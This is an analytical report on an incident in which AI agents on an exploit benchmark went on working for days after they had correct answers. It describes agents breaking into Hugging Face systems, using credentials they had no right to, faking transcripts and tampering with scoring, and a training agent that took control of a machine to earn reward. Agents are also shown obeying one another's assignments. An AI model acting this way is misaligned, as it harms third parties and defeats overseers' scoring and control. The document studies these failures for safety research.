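| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.144 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

An agent that is 90% sure of a method check expects to fail whether it submits or keeps working. Its chance of passing is 10% if it submits and 14.4% if it can keep working without penalty. The gain is only 4.4 percentage points, but it makes a pass 44% more likely. If the work carries no risk and no penalty, any value of $p$ above zero favours continuing, provided the work has some chance of success.

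The July agents probably faced almost no penalty for extra work. Many had budgets that lasted for days, and neither account mentions a penalty for using them. The risk of losing the answer was harder to judge, because it includes the risk that the run stops before the agent submits, as happened to many of them on July 12. But an agent that strongly expects a method check can accept a high risk, since it already regards the answer it has as nearly worthless. At $p = 0.9$ and with no penalty for extra work, continuing is worthwhile as long as the chance of spoiling the answer is below 45%.

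Some July agents reasoned in this way about tests that endangered their own runs. In one case METR describes, a coordinating agent told another to go ahead with a test only if it accepted "permadeath", the near-certain failure of its task if the test went wrong. The second agent, believing that it had already seen its flag too early and that nothing could repair this, decided to run the test.

The calculation also helps explain why such work can last for days. The agent faces the same choice after each failed attempt. Failure should lower its estimate of $q$, but if $p = 0.9$, attempts carry no penalty and the other numbers are unchanged, $q$ has to fall from 5% to about 0.1% before submitting becomes the better choice. If each attempt carries a penalty of 0.02, the agent should stop once $q$ falls below about 2.3%. An agent with a large budget that it can use without penalty can therefore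 fail many times and still have a reason to try again.

The same formula covers agents that avoided looking at their flags. They believed that seeing the flag would lower $q$, so their best plan was to put off calculating it until their budget was almost gone. If they had found no acceptable record by then, they could still submit the calculated flag in case nobody checked the method. For these agents, $r$ is mainly the chance of leaving the calculation too late. Any agent following this plan when its run was cut off on July 12 would have lost that fallback.

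Knowing for certain whether a method check existed was worth little to a single agent in this position. Suppose an agent puts the probability of a check at $p = 0.9$ and faces no penalty for extra work except a 1% risk to its answer. If it learned there was a check, it would keep working, as it would have anyway. If it learned there was none, it would submit and avoid the 1% risk. Knowing would raise its overall chance of passing only from 14.4% to 14.5%. Learning how a check works could be worth much more, because it might raise $q$, the chance that further work satisfies the check. Doubling $q$ to 10% would raise the agent's overall chance to 18.9%. This fits METR's finding that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, though they also tried to learn whether submissions had passed.

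### What the score leaves out

The inequality does not include effects on anyone outside the test. A break-in at another company affects the decision only if it changes one of the four quantities, for example by revealing how the scorer works or causing the evaluator to stop the run. If a harmful method and a harmless one have the same chance of producing an acceptable record, an agent that cares only about its score has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

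The agents could be aware of the harm and still continue. METR quotes the reasoning of one agent, which wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

An agent can of course care about harm even though the scorer does not measure it. Let $h$ be the chance of passing that the agent would give up to avoid the harm. Continuing then pays only when

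$$pq > (1-p)r + c + h$$

The gain from continuing can never exceed $q$, the chance that the harmful plan works, even for an agent that is certain its method will be checked. If $q$ is 5%, an agent that would give up a 5% chance of passing to avoid breaking into a stranger's servers should refuse at every value of $p$. A modest aversion to harm is enough at that level, but the aversion needed grows with $q$, so an agent that holds back today might not once it is better at breaking in.

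Some of the July agents did consider particular harms. One found a way to email the owner of a restricted dataset and considered asking for access. It first sought the other agents' consent, and one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The first agent dropped the idea. Another agent noticed that it could restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, but it kept using credentials it had no right to. In both cases, the agents ruled out a specific act but did not address the larger intrusion.

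In the last row of the table, where $p = 1$, the agent is certain that its method will be checked. It values submitting now at 0 and continuing at 0.05, so it continues, whether or not the check exists. If OpenAI had run the published method check, agents with these estimates would have had good reason to behave as they did in July.

The agents only had to believe that their method might be checked for further work to be attractive. The work was futile because there was no such check. If OpenAI had convinced them of this, $p$ would have been zero and they could have done no better than to submit, but OpenAI would then have passed them for flags they had only calculated. When a test does check the method, describing the scoring accurately does not remove the incentive to keep working.

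How the agent responds to this incentive depends partly on the task, because $q$ includes both honest and dishonest ways of passing. On an unsolvable task, the honest part of $q$ is zero unless the evaluator gives credit for reporting that the task is impossible. The inequality can still hold, so it can't be used to tell a diligent agent from a dishonest one.

### One agent's rough percentages

The July agent that first proposed sending messages from beyond the end of a run weighed the benefit of one further step against its risk before dropping it. It had estimated a more than 90% chance that its calculated flag was right and a more than 10% risk that the step would spoil its submission. In the reasoning that METR quotes, it then revised both estimates against the step, to a less than 5% chance of helping and a risk of perhaps more than 20%.

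The arithmetic supports the agent's decision, even on the generous assumption that the step always leads to a pass unless it spoils the submission. If the first pair of figures is exactly 90% and 10%, the agent has a 90% chance of passing whether or not it takes the step. If the flag is 95% likely to be right and the step has a 20% risk of spoiling the submission, the agent has a 95% chance of passing if it submits without taking the step and an 80% chance if it takes it.

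These figures reflect the agent's doubt about whether it had the right flag, so they are not estimates of $p$. The agent was unsure because OpenAI might have generated the flags with a secret value other than the one in the public formula. Because the agent expected a strict judge to reject the step, $q$ is zero for that step, and no value of $p$ can justify any risk or effort. A plan with some chance of satisfying a judge might have been justified.

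The example shows that at least one agent weighed further work by its chance of success and its risk, and stopped when the balance was poor. It is weak evidence about the other agents, because METR's account gives no figure for how likely they thought a method check was, and not every agent considered only its own score. The agent that was pressured to keep its promise to run a risky test concluded in its reasoning, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". It was counting the result's value to the other agents, which a calculation of its own chance of passing would omit, though it also noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget.

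### The paperclip counter and the cauldron

The idea that a limited goal can justify unlimited work is older than language-model agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extremely capable machine whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it still cannot be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory of making them may be false. Since it has no other goal, it counts them again, inspects each one and builds more computers to check its own reasoning. *Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of the chapter, gives a version with ten paperclips, in which becoming more certain that there are ten is always worth more to the machine than doing nothing.

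Bostrom also considered widening the target to, for example, anything from 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips, but the machine would still have some doubt about whether it had hit the target. Another remedy is to let the machine stop searching once it finds a plan with, say, a 95% chance of success, but the first such plan might not be modest. This second remedy would not have stopped a July agent that was 90% sure of a method check, because the agent would have estimated that submitting its flag had only a 10% chance of success.

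Soares (2017) made the same point in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, using the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron in *Fantasia*. The broom gets its score when the cauldron is full and nothing extra for more water. But if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will still use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly. Soares attributes this to the instruction to maximise the expected score, which turns a bounded goal into an open-ended one.

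Soares suggests two doubts that might keep the broom working: the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might require the water to stand slightly above the brim. The second doubt is about the scoring rule rather than the cauldron, and it closely resembles the July agents' doubt. Soares also identifies a separate fault in the broom's instructions. The broom's score leaves out many other things Mickey cares about, just as the July agents' score left out Hugging Face.

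In the examples of Bostrom's machine and the broom, the doubt is tiny, and further work uses almost no resources and does almost no harm. A broom that is 99.9% sure should add another bucket only if the bucket is about a thousand times more likely to help than to do damage. With the earlier values of 5% and 1%, it should stop. Critics can reasonably object that real work nearly always uses some resources or carries some risk, and that even a very small amount of either is enough to outweigh a very small doubt.

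This objection is much weaker in the July case. An agent that had read its instructions and the ExploitGym paper had reason to be very unsure of the scoring rule, and continuing can then be worthwhile even when the work is risky. Also, the machine can only learn whether it has succeeded by recounting its paperclips, while many of the July agents were trying to change what the scorer would see.

### Whether language models choose this way

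This analysis assumes that the agent tries to maximise its expected score, and there are good reasons to doubt that language models do so. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. A system rewarded for putting rubbish away may become good at recognising rubbish and inclined to seek it out, without having any interest in the reward. An agent trained on demanding tasks could similarly acquire a habit of working until its instructions seem satisfied, and it would then carry on in July without weighing anything like $p$, $q$ and $r$.

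Experiments on risky choices give another reason to doubt that agents consistently maximise expected score. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tests whether five language models follow prospect theory, a theory of human choice in which people take bigger gambles when they feel they are losing than when they feel they are ahead, even if the average payoff is the same. The paper concludes that the models do show such patterns, and that their choices depend on how the scenario is described as well as on the gains and losses. A consistent maximiser would not change its choice if the same odds were described differently.

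Other experiments are more favourable to the calculation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examines how models decide about contracts that can bring a profit or a loss, and finds their decisions approximately rational given the chances of success that the models themselves report. This tests whether a model acts sensibly on its own estimates, which may be wrong. The July agents could likewise have chosen reasonably based on a false belief about the scorer.

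That paper also finds that models differ in their aversion to risk, as does *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), in which Claude is more willing to take risks than GPT and Gemini. These differences matter less here than misjudged probabilities, because a run can only pass or fail. When the work itself carries no penalty, a cautious agent and a bold one both do best by choosing the option more likely to pass. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* finds systematic distortions in how models treat probabilities, although their choices still tend to favour the options most likely to succeed. If an agent treated a 5% chance of satisfying the judge as 10%, the threshold for work without a penalty would fall from one in six to one in eleven.

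The best reply to Turner's objection is that the calculation requires only that an agent become more inclined to continue as a method check seems more likely, and less inclined as the work becomes riskier or less promising. The agent doesn't have to want reward or work out an expected score, so agents with different aims can meet this condition. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares models that pursue reward over a whole run with those that pursue the return on a single action, and argues that the two behave alike in typical cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that beliefs about scoring affect behaviour. It found that, as training went on, an OpenAI model sided more with what it believed its grader rewarded.

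This reply justifies using the inequality to predict which changes make an agent more or less likely to continue, but not treating one in six, or any other threshold, as the point at which a real agent would stop. Prospect theory also predicts that people gamble most when they believe they are already losing, as an agent that considers itself "poisoned" does. If language models share this tendency, such an agent may keep working, and take greater risks, even when the inequality favours submitting.

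## How far the belief explains what the agents did

The simplest account of the July case is that the agents worked on for days because they expected a method check. OpenAI comes close to this account when it writes that in many cases reasoning about the scorer "caused the agents to continue working". The account rests on four claims:

1. The agents had the right flags, or could calculate them.
2. They believed that the scorer would check their method.
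3. This belief was their reason for going on.
4. Without it, they would have stopped.

The evidence gets weaker down the list.

### Flags in hand and a check expected

There is little doubt that most agents already had the right flag. OpenAI states that they did, and any agent on the channel could calculate its own. However, the agents had confirmed the formula on only one task, so those with other tasks had to assume that OpenAI had generated their flags the same way. Neither account gives the number of agents that had avoided looking at their flags.

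The agents also clearly expected a method check, though perhaps not with certainty. The post that OpenAI quotes passed on the paper's rule and added that a calculated flag "MAY FAIL". The agents' actions are better evidence than their writing. They warned newcomers not to look at their flags, and METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its transcripts showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions. An agent would have no reason to alter that record if it expected the scorer only to compare two strings.

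The agents did not all reach this belief independently. PHASEONE10841 passed it to its successor as an established fact, and many others probably picked it up from the channel without reading the paper. Agreement among hundreds of agents is therefore weak evidence that the belief was well founded, but the way it spread is no reason to doubt that they held it.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

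The most direct evidence about motives comes from METR's classification of 100 agents that joined the intrusion between about 8:00 and 9:00 UTC on July 11, the hour when the most agents joined. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and tagged every reason for joining that it detected.

| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
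| A solution to their task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents averaged between three and four tags each, and at least 86 of them must have had the two most common tags, so the tags alone cannot show which reason mattered most. GPT-5.6 Sol also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose understanding the scorer or getting its source code for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30%.

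These figures support the idea that the belief was one reason the agents kept going, because an agent convinced that its flag was enough would have had little to gain from the scorer's code. But there were other reasons to want the code. Even an agent that never thought about a method check could have wanted it to confirm that the formula gave the right flag. Some agents also thought that part of the scorer might run on Hugging Face's systems, where they could reach it directly.

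The classification also covers only the decision to join the intrusion. By then, some agents had been able to calculate their flags for more than two days, and METR has no similar count of their reasons for not submitting on July 9 or 10. Many agents joined without a definite plan. The agent that became a leading coordinator hoped to find records of earlier agents' attempts at its task. It reasoned that even if all of them had failed, their "logs could have novel exploration", and that with its large budget it could "help broader ecosystem".

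The work that agents chose before the intrusion is stronger evidence than the tags. METR believes that most of the activity on the channel between the evening of July 9 and the start of the intrusion went into replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, altering transcripts, and interfering with the scoring. All three are pointless for an agent that has the right flag and thinks the flag is enough. A general habit of persistence could explain why an agent kept working for days, but not why so many agents spent that time trying to make a flag look honestly won.

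This choice of work also helps separate the motive of following instructions from that of satisfying the scorer. OpenAI's instructions required the intended vulnerability, and the agents expected the scorer to require it too, so an agent might have held back a calculated flag simply to follow its instructions. But an agent that tried to fake the required break-in did so to satisfy the scorer, since faking it broke the instructions.

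### How much weight the counts can bear

METR did not have time to inspect the classification in detail and warns that it may contain errors. The classifier was one of the models involved in the incident, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not notice the classifier lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

Counts like these also depend on how strictly the classifier applies its criteria. The 20% figure for interest in altering records is based on narrow criteria. Earlier estimates were around 50%, based on looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scoring. METR reports only one version of the motive counts, so it is hard to say how much different criteria would change them.

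OpenAI also influenced what METR could examine and publish. It set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions, none of them about how the behaviour arose in training. It limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrases many others. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. However, the removed material includes some context about how OpenAI trained and used the internal research model, which would help to determine whether training had made the model persist regardless of what it believed about the scorer.

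METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Even a perfect count of the reasons agents state would not show what caused their actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and that its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. When they tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, the models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. They conclude that the important question is whether the model would have behaved differently if it had believed something else.

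Others who have read many such transcripts are similarly cautious. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* likens fitting a model's reasoning into one coherent story to "reading tea leaves". Another LessWrong post, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, describes reasoning with so many layers of guesswork about what the evaluators want that it "permits nearly any interpretation". METR also marks several passages in its extracts whose meaning it could not establish.

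### Unsolvable tasks, large budgets and other agents

The main rival explanation is that the agents were stuck. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly make up only 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the channel. If that percentage counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, and only about 15 of them were among the 700 that OpenAI's models had answered correctly before. Agents with one of those 700 tasks hardly ever discussed it on the channel.

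More than 198 tasks are probably unsolvable. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability.

The concentration on unsolved tasks shows that the belief alone was not enough to produce days of extra work. Agents with solvable tasks had the same warning in their instructions, but few of them seem to have reached the channel. They could pass honestly, and presumably most of them did.

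Unsolvable tasks are a good explanation of why agents went to the channel for help, but a weaker one of why they stayed after they could calculate their flags. By then they could submit a correct answer, so they had a reason to continue only if they thought a correct answer might not be enough. The belief that their method would be checked therefore seems to have kept them from submitting.

Two earlier incidents show that a stuck agent may break rules even when no method check is involved. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to break into the internal software service to reach them. On May 13, another agent was missing a protein database file and used a user's exposed credentials to search for it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's account of these incidents contains no mention of concern about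 how a scorer would judge the method. But neither agent had its answer yet, so both had good reason to think their tasks were unfinished. The incidents therefore don't show what a stuck agent does once it has the answer.

Whatever an agent's motive, it could not have worked for days without a large reasoning budget. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining the channel could rise with the amount of reasoning it was allowed, and some of the limits were far above those in OpenAI's public products. An agent that loses nothing by using its budget also has reason to try unlikely plans, as the expected-score calculation shows.

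Training may have made the agents less willing to give up. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal research model and found that agents increasingly explored parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. A model with many such experiences might try to get around any obstacle, including a method check that it only expects. In that case the belief would explain what the agents worked on, but much of their persistence would come from training.

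The influence of other agents is harder to separate from the belief. Once agents reached the channel, they received requests and assignments that METR thinks they may have taken as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Another recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems and paused, but a third agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

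METR noticed no agents leaving the risky work to others and waiting for the results, as some probably would have done if every agent had cared only about its own score. Agents often joined whatever project was under way without much thought about whether it would help their own task. The expected method check may explain why the project existed, while a disposition to help explains why these agents worked on it. This limits how much the belief explains, because an agent that was helping others might have continued even if it had been sure its own work would pass.

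### A failed metagame

OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame". The term comes from tabletop games, where metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya that applies the term to a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario.

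Under this definition, a model can metagame and be wrong. In the study's example, a model might correctly recognise that it is being tested but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, when it rewards refusing dangerous instructions. Similarly, the July agents were right that a program would score them but wrong about what it checked.

The study's definition of metagaming excludes cases where the task itself supplies all the available information about scoring. OpenAI had told the July agents that other approaches would fail, so an agent that only took this warning seriously was not metagaming by this definition. The term fits better when agents looked up the paper and the public code, guessed that a judge would search for the first appearance of the flag, and tried to learn how the scorer ran.

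The study covers a stretch of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training. At successive points, a monitoring model read o3's written reasoning on tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour and on hard engineering tasks. Metagaming became more common on both. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were alignment tests. On the engineering tasks, this share stayed at zero.

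Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also became more likely to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there. OpenAI has also seen metagaming increase during more recent training runs.

One of the tests resembles the July case. The model receives an impossible software task and is checked for falsely claiming to have finished it. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of samples late in this stretch of training and in 58.3% of samples from the released o3. In one transcript, the model reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits and whether they will catch its workaround. So an OpenAI model had reasoned about a hidden check of its method, on an impossible task, before the July agents did.

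Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. In recent samples, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of its internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. Tests with impossible tasks and visible stakes seem to cause it far more often, and ExploitGym had many impossible tasks.

More metagaming did not reliably lead to worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, its reasoning about oversight and reward increased greatly, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The study is good evidence that training can make a model think more about the grader, but much weaker evidence that this thinking determines what the model does.

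### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested that link by changing a model's beliefs and measuring how its behaviour changed. They took versions of o3 from different points in its capabilities training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

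Both copies then took a coding test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and cannot finish the task without it. The measure is the difference between the two copies, which Højmark and colleagues call the grader gap:

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a behaviour, in this case breaking the promise. $G_f$ means the model has learned that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means it has learned that the developer prefers the opposite. A model that ignores the grader and follows the developer would have a negative gap.

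| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the developer, so the experiment shows cause and effect, which METR's transcripts cannot. It also suggests that further training made the model's honesty depend more on its beliefs about the grader, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In a separate check on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average gap on coding style from 33 to 86 points.

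Unlike these models, the July agents got their belief from instructions, a paper and one another's messages, and most of them ran on the internal research model. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the belief in the prompt, because a model may distrust what it reads there or recognise it as a test. They also gave the grader and the developer conflicting preferences, whereas the July agents thought that both wanted the same method. They acknowledge in a footnote that models can be mistaken about what a grader rewards, but they do not investigate this. The experiment makes it plausible that a belief about scoring could have driven the July agents, but it does not measure how strongly it did.

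There is also some theory about why training might produce such a tendency. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

In biology, $z$ is the level of the trait in an individual, $w$ is that individual's number of offspring, and $\bar{w}$ is the average number of offspring. A trait that tends to occur in successful individuals spreads even if it doesn't help them succeed. In training, the reward takes the place of reproductive success.

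The paper first illustrates this with a simulated learner that chooses from a fixed table of actions. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, but the experimenters also gave the actions a second trait that was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation tracked the change closely. A trait that none of the actions had could not spread.

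Reasoning about the grader could become more common in the same way, without anyone intending to reward it, if it tends to accompany well-graded work. It could also become more common because it helps models score well. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader's preferences does this in many different environments, and they expect models to rely on it more as training continues. Their prediction is about training in general, and too little has been published about the internal research model's training to test it on the July case.

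### Whether the agents would have stopped

The claim that the agents would have stopped without the belief has the least support, because nobody has published a rerun of the July tasks with the scoring rule stated differently. The only evidence comes from agents that happened to expect a more lenient scorer. The training agent that copied a software library decided it only needed to solve the task, and submitted. One of the July agents thought a simple check of the flag would probably pass it, and gave up its planned experiment minutes before submitting. Both cases fit the claim, but the first involved a different task and the second agent was already near the end of its budget.

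After the incident, OpenAI tested a different kind of change. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. Some of those instructions tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The result shows that the software and instructions around a persistent model can greatly change what it does. It does not show what would happen if an agent learned that the flag was enough. The evaluation also counts only attacks on infrastructure, so it would miss an agent that kept working harmlessly for days after finding its flag.

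A proper rerun may well give a mixed result. A submission ends the run, so an agent that believed its flag was enough could stop at once with full marks. But an agent with a large budget could stay to help others first without lowering its own score, and the July agents often helped without any benefit to themselves. If all of them had known that a flag was enough, though, they would have had no shared problem to work on.

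The internal research model matters most for such an experiment, but it is no longer available. OpenAI stopped all training and use of it on July 25, four days before METR's investigation began. METR could not query the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted research access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still in use, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the intrusion. A rerun with Sol could show whether the belief can keep an agent working after it has the answer, but not how much of the July activity the belief caused.

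## Other reasons agents carry on, and how to tell them apart

Agents also keep going after they have the answer for reasons unrelated to expecting a method check. Their reasoning may run on, or they may fail to notice that the task is done. They may be sensibly re-checking a doubtful answer, following the test software's instructions to continue, or doing extra work nobody requested. All five happen on tasks the agent can complete, unlike persistence on unsolvable tasks.

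### Reasoning that runs past the answer

Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they could often answer correctly well before the reasoning ends. To measure how early, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, split each model's reasoning into steps at the line breaks and made the model answer from every partial version. The model could have stopped at the first version that gave the right answer.

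On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps but could have stopped after 29.9. Its reasoning reached the right answer at some point on 91.7% of the problems, but it finished with the right answer on only 58.3%, so on about a third of the problems it reached the right answer and didn't keep it. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking, and use "verbose" for extra reasoning that leaves a right answer unchanged.

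Some of these early answers may have been lucky guesses, because a model that answers hundreds of times has many chances to be right. But lucky guesses should make harmful overthinking more common when the model chooses from a list, and Caldarella and colleagues point out that in their tests on questions with images, it was less common in that case (11%) than when the model had to write its own answer (24%). *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead marks the first step at which the model's provisional answer matches its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. Across five models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after this point.

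Such reasoning can lengthen a run, but it produces text rather than actions. It would not lead an agent to spend days trying to change how its answer looked to a scorer.

### Failure to notice that the task is done

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated completing a task from recognising that it is complete. They tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw the house through a first-person camera, received no signal when an action worked, and had to finish with a report on the state of the task. One score recorded whether the house ended up in the right state, and the other also required a correct report.

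Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B were almost equal on the first score, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but on the second Doubao scored 37.1% and InternVL only 17.4%. InternVL achieved the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of these it ran out of steps without reporting, and most of its actions after reaching the goal just moved it around the house. When models reported correctly, they did so an average of one or two steps after reaching the goal. The agents therefore either recognised success almost at once or missed it, which means the long delays were not careful double-checking.

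An agent that misses the point where its task is complete can also spoil the result. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes one that had to add a sheet to an Excel file. It added the sheet, failed to signal that it was done, and kept adding more sheets.

The July agents do not fit this description, because they discussed their flags at length and knew that the flags were probably right.

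An agent may also carry on because it doesn't know when to stop. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 transcripts of several agents working together into 14 types. One type, being unaware of the conditions for stopping, made up 12.4% of the failures. But in one of the paper's examples, a program standing in for the user keeps replying "Continue", and an agent that receives those replies may know it has finished and carry on only because it is told to.

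### Test software that sends the agent back to work

Evaluators often deliberately include such prompting because agents tend to stop before they have used their full ability. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) compares two versions of a test of software exploitation. In one, the run ends when the agent stops. In the other, the software sends the same prompt to keep working each time the agent stops, and the agent summarises its progress whenever its memory fills up. Both models compared, DeepSeek and MiMo, averaged more verified capabilities in the second version.

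*EdgeBench* (2026) goes further and prevents agents from stopping before a 12-hour budget runs out. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which studies whether persistent agents break rules, sends an agent back up to six times if it stops before the task is complete. Each message that sends it back begins with a notice that it comes from the software, so that the agent does not mistake it for a message from a user insisting on the task or granting permission.

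The wording of these messages is another variable. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares two set-ups that differ only in this text. One tells the agent to continue until it has completed the task, and the other to continue as long as it can proceed confidently. The second is meant to make the agent hand back control when it is unsure.

If the software sends a message every time an agent stops, it will also send an agent that already has full marks back to work. What the agent does next meets the definition of over-acting, but the software caused it. An investigator can easily recognise this cause if the transcript includes the software's messages, because new work begins right after one of them.

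### Checking a doubtful answer again

*LAMB* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, counts an action as redundant only if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and prepares no later step. This is judged by what the agent could have known before acting. By this standard, checking again after making a change is often necessary.

Caldarella and colleagues provide evidence that some late reasoning is useful. In one experiment, they stopped the model once its answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row. The average length of its reasoning fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 63.2%, so some of the reasoning they cut would have corrected a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) finds that an answer becomes much more credible when a model tries alternatives and returns to it, but treats a long series of checks on an already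 correct answer as excess.

One sign of honest re-checking is that its outcome could change what the agent submits. The July agent that extracted a real flag from its own target and compared it with the calculated one was checking its answer in this sense. An agent that tried to hide the calculation was not checking its answer, because hiding the calculation could not affect whether the flag was correct.

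### Work that nobody asked for

Coding agents often change programs that need no change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real bug reports, applied the correct fix to each program, and then gave the report to an agent as if the bug were still there. The right response was to leave the code alone, though the agent could add tests or comments. The five models made needless changes in 35–65% of cases.

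The instructions had a large effect. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

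In the last two rows, Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed at nearly the same rate under both instructions (79.5% and 81.0%), but it left the code alone much more often when the instruction treated doing nothing as a proper outcome. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what the agent "believes its success criteria are". Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to think made no significant difference.

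Permission to change nothing also made Sonnet more likely to leave bugs unfixed. The researchers gave agents 150 programs with a faulty fix that still needed work. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when also told it could change nothing.

This cause is the closest of the five to the July pattern, since both depend on what the agent thinks counts as success. But the coding agents made a change because they assumed someone expected one, while the July agents worked on how they appeared to have obtained an answer.

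Agents can also do extra work outside the task. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests and counted unrequested actions, such as deleting unrelated files. On matched tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate was zero when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to touch and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

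### Orne's volunteers

People also persist at pointless work when they think a test has a purpose they cannot see. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne described looking for a task so dull that ordinary volunteers would refuse to continue, so he could compare them with people under hypnosis.

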